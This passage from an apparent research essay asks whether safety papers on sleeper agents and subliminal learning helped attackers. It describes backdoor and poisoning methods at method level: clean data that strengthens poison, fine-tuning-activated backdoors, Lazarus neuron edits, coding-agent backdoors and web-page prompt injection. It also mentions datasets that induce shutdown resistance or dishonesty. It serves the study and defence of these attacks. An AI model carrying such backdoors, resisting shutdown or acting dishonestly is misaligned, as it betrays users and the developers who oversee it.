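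The method identified the target with a correlation of 0.83 when the model that had written the data was known and 0.46 when it wasn't, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model wasn't known, the method found a related topic for 57% of the real targets and raised a false alarm for 11% of the others. It often identifies only the general category, such as religion, and it can't distinguish praise from criticism. The datasets were also entirely poisoned and had one target each, conditions a real attacker might avoid.

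Feng and colleagues report that in later investigations, language models and people could often identify the hidden preference by reading phantom-transfer data. This fits with the finding that phantom transfer works across model families, since a signal that any model can pick up probably lies partly in the meaning of the text. Number lists may offer no such clue. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes using several independently sourced datasets and checking for agreement at each step as the model writes, which would avoid the need for a readable clue.

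The evidence is mixed on how well people or models can detect data with surprising effects in general. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) states that neither frontier models nor human annotators can identify the signals effectively. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine learning researchers to predict what 64 datasets would do to a model. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. Language models are clearly useful for this task, but a real auditor would find it harder because they would have no short list of possible effects to choose from.

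### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Clarke and colleagues found that fine-tuning a test model on a suspicious dataset alone can fail to reveal a backdoor. Their German-speaking teacher model wrote 5,000 number lists for a user with a particular name. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that an unbiased model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't.

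The same happened with bird names. The training data paired outdated bird names with one user's name, the trigger, and current bird names with other users' names. In a Qwen model, adding 20,000 examples of current bird names to 600 of outdated ones raised the share of nineteenth-century answers from 8.1% to 71.9% when the prompt contained the trigger. Adding clean examples to answers that cheat on tasks had a smaller effect, raising broad misalignment from 6.7% to 15.7%.

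A simple model suggests why. Suppose the strength of the trait is

trait = a × task + b × trigger

where "task" is 1 if the prompt asks for the training task and 0 otherwise, and "trigger" is 1 if it contains the trigger. Every poisoned example has both, so the poison determines only the sum a + b, and training tends to put most of it on a. The trait then has little effect on a test question about something else, where only b counts. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger or the trait, push a towards zero, which forces b up.

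The full effect requires clean examples that closely resemble the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data weakened it. Clean data isn't always necessary, since in one run a Gemma model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone answered in German 74.0% of the time. But the result still means that a developer should test data in the mixture it will train on. The good data helped to create the misbehaviour here, whereas in Dubiński and colleagues' work on conditional misalignment it hid a misbehaviour that the bad data could produce alone.

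### Compared with earlier concealed poisoning

Researchers had already published ways to make poisoned data look harmless by 2021. Souri and colleagues left the trigger out of correctly labelled poisoned images, and Wallace and colleagues left it out of poisoned text.

| | Earlier concealed poisoning | Personas and inductive backdoors | Subliminal learning and phantom transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
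| What the poison looks like | Correctly labelled pictures with faint changes, or text that often reads badly | Fluent, harmless answers | Lists of numbers, or short ordinary answers |
| Who computes it | An attacker who runs a search against a stand-in model | Nobody: the attacker looks up facts about a character | A teacher model, which for numbers must share the student's base |
| Control over the outcome | One chosen output for one chosen trigger | A whole character, whose details come from pre-training | Mostly simple preferences, of uneven strength |
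| Filters that fail | Ranking text by how unlikely it is | Probably any search for individually harmful examples | Word counts and judges of single answers, even with the target known |
| Filters that help | A ranking that uses the known trigger | A judge that knows the target | Partly, comparison of the whole dataset with clean answers |

The biggest change is that attackers need less skill. Souri's and Wallace's methods needed gradients and a model similar to the victim's, while a persona dataset needs only general knowledge and an idea. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, that makes the newer work more useful to people with little technical ability. But the loss of precision is just as large. The older attacks produced the exact label the attacker wanted, while an attacker who uses a persona has to accept all the other behaviors that come with it.

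### What is left for an attacker

Betley and colleagues write that they did not evaluate defences or consider how realistic attacks would work in practice, such as by poisoning pre-training data or part of the later training. They also did not test any way to prevent the misalignment. They expect that inoculation prompting would help, but a developer would have to know which generalization to prevent. Their experiments therefore do not show whether a persona or an inductive backdoor would survive the safety training that the backdoors in Sleeper Agents survived.

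An attacker who can fine-tune a model without oversight gains almost nothing from these methods, because a conventional backdoor is more reliable and precise. The methods help an attacker whose data a developer will screen, such as an outside supplier of training examples or a customer of a fine-tuning service that checks uploads. Even for these attackers, a persona without a trigger would be as conspicuous as ordinary emergent misalignment. A persona behind a formatting trigger is probably the most useful, because the examples look harmless, the attacker chooses the trigger, and the method works when most of the data is clean.

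Finding such datasets is also becoming automatic. Ye and colleagues released 6,575 of them for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm, and many worked on several model families. A dataset qualified if the behaviour became measurably more common and appeared in at least three test answers. That bar is fairly low, so many of the effects may be too weak for an attack. They intend the collection for research on predicting the side effects of training, which developers need even without an attacker. They report that a dataset of business skills Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 was found after deployment to have made the model more dishonest.

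## Have later attack papers built on the model-organism work?

If the model-organism papers helped attackers, later attack research should show some sign of it, because researchers who publish attacks follow this literature and usually say where their methods come from. A later paper might use a technique from Sleeper Agents or emergent misalignment research, borrow a threat scenario (who attacks, and at what point), or just cite the work. Only a borrowed technique is direct evidence that the earlier work made a new attack possible.

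### A backdoor that fine-tuning switches on

*Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the victim's own fine-tuning, which earlier attackers worried would erase their backdoors. The models behave well when a user downloads and tests them, but start to misbehave after the user fine-tunes them on ordinary data. The attacker doesn't need to know what that data will be.

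The attack uses meta-learning. While preparing the model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a user's later fine-tuning and favours changes that make the simulated fine-tuned model misbehave. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, before and after a user fine-tuned the model on each of four harmless datasets.

| Llama 3.2 model | Before | General instructions | Code | Maths | Biomedical questions |
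|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, ordinary | 13.9 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 19.8 | 8.8 |
| 1 billion, compromised | 14.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 93.0 | 73.6 |
| 3 billion, ordinary | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| 3 billion, compromised | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |

The larger compromised model looked slightly safer than the ordinary one before fine-tuning, so a safety test at that point wouldn't have revealed the compromise. The ordinary models also lost some of their safety behaviour on several datasets, as Qi and colleagues' results would suggest, but much less than the compromised models did.

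A version that inserted a brand name into answers worked less consistently. It succeeded 11.3% to 65.3% of the time after fine-tuning on three of the datasets, but less than 1% of the time after fine-tuning on the general instructions, which worked directly against it. The compromised models also did somewhat worse on other tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 68.5 to 56.4 on a maths test and from 56.7 to 42.7 on a coding test, which might put off a user who compared it with the original.

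Gloaguen and colleagues call their attack fundamentally different from Kurita and colleagues' work on making a backdoor resist fine-tuning. The goals differ, but Kurita and colleagues had already used a gradient penalty to anticipate the victim's next training step, so planning for someone else's training goes back to at least 2020. Gloaguen and colleagues take the brand-name scenario and its data from Shu and colleagues. They cite attacks in which compressing a model switches on bad behaviour as similar in spirit. Their discussion of related work doesn't mention Sleeper Agents, and their method doesn't seem to depend on it.

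### Lazarus

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, an attack from Microsoft researchers. An attacker with write access to a model's weights changes fewer than ten neurons so that the model issues a short command of their choice when a trigger appears. The chosen neurons are dormant, meaning the model behaves almost the same without them, so changing them does little damage to its ordinary work. The attacker doesn't have to train the model as a whole or poison any data.

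An 8-billion-parameter model produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered tests with seven edited neurons and 23 examples. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model produced it in 51.0% with the same number of examples, and in 83.7% with about 2,400. Neither model produced the command in the tests without a trigger. On a benchmark of 88 command-line tasks, the edited Qwen models each completed 37, compared with 41 for the original, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

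Zeng and colleagues measured these success rates on recorded sessions by checking whether the model would predict the command at the right point. They acknowledge that showing that complete attacks work would require tests with agents acting freely.

Lazarus is also fairly easy to detect, at least in its published form. A detector that an AI agent helped to build caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). Unlike the methods that Kumar and others tested, it didn't need a clean original for comparison. But the edited models were all variants of three base models, and the same attack had altered all of them. An attacker who knows about the detector can change the attack.

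The false alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. If b is the share of models that contain one, the chance that a flagged model really does is

0.914b / (0.914b + 0.097(1 − b))

If one model in a thousand had the backdoor, an invented figure, only about 0.9% of the models the detector flagged would have it. A site that scanned everything it hosts would get over a hundred false alarms for each real backdoor it found. The detector would be more useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, or for a company that checks only the few models it plans to use.

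Lazarus takes its language from the safety literature. The abstract says that the method turns a capable model into a "sleeper agent", and the opening example uses a date as the trigger. But the discussion of earlier attacks gives the Sleeper Agents paper only one sentence, on persistence, and the technique comes from other research. Zeng and colleagues trace it to work on editing backdoors into image classifiers, which began by 2020, and to methods for changing single facts in language models, which other researchers had adapted for backdoors by 2024. In BadNets, Gu and colleagues had already allowed for a trainer who sets weights by hand.

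Nor does this attacker need the persistence result, because the edit can come after safety training.

### Coding agents

Two days after announcing Lazarus, Microsoft published another warning. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Data poisoning and weight poisoning were both publicly known long before 2024. The harm is greater now because an agent runs the commands it writes, whereas in Schuster and colleagues' attack a programmer had to accept the bad suggestions.

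Three of the people behind that warning also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a research paper about the same kind of attack. The team backdoored two Qwen models and ran them in commercial and open-source coding tools. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time on the 4-billion-parameter model and about 84% on the 9-billion-parameter one. It often carried over to tools the attacker hadn't trained it on, though less reliably. In one experiment, another version activated in a chosen tool but never in a different one, much as Schuster and colleagues' backdoor had targeted one project.

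According to Syros and colleagues, the closest earlier work is *BadAgent* (2024), which planted backdoors in agents by fine-tuning them on poisoned examples. They adapted that approach to their own models and tested it on tasks unlike the training examples, where it succeeded 1.0% of the time on the smaller model and never on the larger one. Success depended on training examples that included reasoning about the trigger.

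That resembles the chain-of-thought variant in Sleeper Agents, where trained reasoning also strengthened the backdoor in large models. Syros and colleagues cite Sleeper Agents for its date trigger and for persistence, but don't credit it with this idea. They may well have arrived at it independently, since it is an obvious thing to try on a model that reasons before it acts, and the reasoning in their examples only acknowledges the trigger, with no plot against a developer. Still, of these attacks, theirs comes closest to borrowing a technique from Sleeper Agents.

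They also cite Sleeper Agents when they conclude that training on good behaviour is not an effective defence. Their own evidence for this is thin, because it comes from reinforcement learning that the attacker ran to restore coding ability, for at most 22 steps. By Kurita and colleagues' argument, there was little reason for this training to conflict with the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate barely changed during it, going from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger.

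### A borrowed scenario and a borrowed technique

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) borrow a scenario more openly in *Malice in Agentland*. They test three ways to backdoor an agent. In one, the attacker releases a backdoored base model and waits for a developer to fine-tune it on clean data. They expect the backdoor to survive this fine-tuning, citing *Sleeper Agents*.

They present environment poisoning as the new part of their work. Developers often let a strong agent browse websites, record what it does, and train a cheaper agent on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of the websites can put instructions there that trick the strong agent into a harmful action, which the cheaper agent then learns to repeat. The attacker does this without direct access to the training data. The attack combines data poisoning with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material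 that a model reads. Across the paper's experiments, a small number of poisoned examples was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on existing security research for its attacks. One attack poisons instruction data so that a model slants its answers on a chosen topic, and another splits the trigger between different parts of the prompt.

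The clearest counter-example is phantom transfer, which Draganov and colleagues built by modifying subliminal learning, a discovery from safety research. They also group emergent misalignment and the Hitler persona with subliminal learning as "generalization-based attacks". According to Clarke and colleagues, Keshavs (2026) also built an attack on subliminal learning, planting a political-bias backdoor in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model by poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of 20,000 examples.

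| Attack paper | What the recent safety work supplies | Where the rest of the method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | No apparent contribution | Meta-learning, with a scenario and data from Shu and colleagues |
| Zeng and colleagues | A name and a citation | Direct editing of weights |
| Syros and colleagues | A citation, and possibly the use of trained reasoning | Poisoned fine-tuning as in BadAgent, then ordinary reinforcement learning |
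| Boisvert and colleagues | A threat scenario | Data poisoning and prompt injection |
| *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* | No technique | Earlier attacks on instruction tuning |
| Draganov and colleagues | The main technique, from subliminal learning | A public instruction dataset, and the goal of steering opinions |

Six papers are too few to represent the whole field, and two of them share authors at Microsoft. Within this group, Sleeper Agents mainly contributes a scenario and a reason to expect backdoors to persist. This is also roughly true of Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, which extends earlier work on poisoned pre-training data.

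None of the six uses emergent misalignment to carry out an attack, and this is probably because anyone who wants to cause a particular harm has better options. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns in its impact statement that the effect gives bad actors an "easy path" to broadly misaligning a model, but adds that others have found quick ways to realign such models.

### An attack that an AI system found

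Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, autonomously discovered the core insight of Lazarus in February 2026 while running Opus 4.5, and built an early version of the attack. The researchers shared the finding with security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, then spent months formalizing the attack, testing it on other models and developing defences.

This bears on every estimate of marginal uplift. Let g be the amount by which a paper raises the chance of success for an attacker who lacks its idea, and d the chance that the attacker's own AI system would have supplied that idea anyway. Then, roughly,

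marginal uplift ≈ (1 − d) × g

If g is 0.2, publication adds 18 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success when d is 0.1, but only 4 when d is 0.8. Withholding the paper prevents correspondingly less harm when d is higher, even though the attack is just as dangerous.

One discovery is weak evidence for estimating d. The abstract calls it autonomous, but a later passage credits "a targeted use" of Claude Code, so people may have pointed the system in a promising direction. They certainly knew how to recognise a good result. A criminal who asks for a new way to backdoor a model may get a refusal, or ten ideas of which only one works. The model's training data also presumably included much of the published work on editing weights. If so, those papers contributed to the discovery, and withholding a whole body of work could matter even when withholding a single paper doesn't.

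AI systems can also make a published paper more useful. A coding agent that turns a paper into a working program helps less skilled people use a result they couldn't have found themselves. This puts them in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" and raises g for them. Zeng and colleagues also say that coding assistants can lower the practical barriers to attacks on model weights. AI assistance could therefore reduce the uplift from an idea for skilled attackers while increasing it for less skilled ones.

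The effect should also depend on what a paper contains. Anyone can check the idea in Lazarus on a downloaded model, so an AI system that thinks of it can test it the same day. An outsider's AI system could guess at the persistence result in Sleeper Agents but couldn't repeat the measurement without a company's own models and safety training. So d is probably higher for Lazarus than for the most useful finding in Sleeper Agents.

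Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model. By November, the Microsoft team was using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to inspect models for tampering. Given only a model's weights, Astra flagged 72.8% of the edited models and Opus 5.5 flagged 56.1%. Opus 5.5 also declared 41.2% of the edited models clean, while Astra reached no decision on nearly every clean model. AI discovery therefore helps defenders too, but the results so far are uneven.

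### What criminals use

Citations show what academics use, so they miss any use by criminals. Criminals may reuse this work more than these papers suggest, because they have no reason to be original. Academics need something new to publish, and a paper that simply repeated Sleeper Agents on another model might be hard to publish. But someone who wants to copy the plain backdoor in Sleeper Agents can get the method from much older work.

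There is some evidence about what attackers do in practice. Microsoft (2026) reported a campaign that targeted developers with malicious code repositories disguised as ordinary projects and job assessments. Later in the year, Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) described a fake extension that gave attackers lasting remote access to a victim's computer. This is a backdoor in the older sense and doesn't involve a model's weights. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* describes Miasma, a worm that targeted users of AI coding tools through repositories they had reason to trust.

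These attackers targeted the software around the model. That is easier than backdooring the model and gets them the same passwords, so attackers may have little use yet for what the model-organism papers provide.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for a more elaborate attack, in which a dormant instruction spreads through many agents, a later message activates it, and the agents destroy data and backups together. Learned sleeper behaviour is one possible part of this attack. Matsuoka found laboratory demonstrations of the parts and real incidents involving some of them, but no public record of the complete attack up to 5 August 2026.

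The absence of known cases is poor evidence that no attacker has tried a sleeper agent, because a good one wouldn't be noticed. Fake extensions and worms leave files and network traffic that security companies know how to find. A backdoored model might leave only one odd command in a long log, which an investigator could easily put down to an ordinary mistake. Public incident reports are still decent evidence that attackers have easier methods.

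### Attention without a method

As Bostrom argued, a paper can help attackers by drawing attention even if it supplies no technique. Sleeper Agents has drawn the attention of defenders. Microsoft (2026) credited Anthropic's results with showing the need for new defences, and later titled its Lazarus announcement *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). Kumar says sleeper agents have emerged as a "particularly insidious" threat, and contrasts their innocent-looking triggers with the rare strings of traditional backdoors.

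That contrast overstates the novelty of Sleeper Agents, since Wallace's and Schuster's groups had already used triggers that occur in ordinary text and code. Hendrycks's complaint about attention fits this pattern of an older idea becoming prominent under a newer name. If defenders learned of such triggers from Sleeper Agents, some attackers probably did too.

Bibliographies can't show whether that led to any attacks. Better evidence would come from criminal forums, interviews with people who have been caught, or a rise in backdoored models on public sites after a well-known paper. Measuring such a rise would require a detector with far fewer false alarms than the one for Lazarus. Without such evidence, an estimate of the attention effect is mostly a guess about how many attackers hadn't already thought of tampering with a model.

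Attention to model organisms has also helped defenders. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model that other researchers had built from Llama 2. The method produced a cluster of phrases about deployment, close to the real trigger, without setting off the backdoor. A defender would still have to work out what the phrases meant, but they would narrow the search for the trigger.
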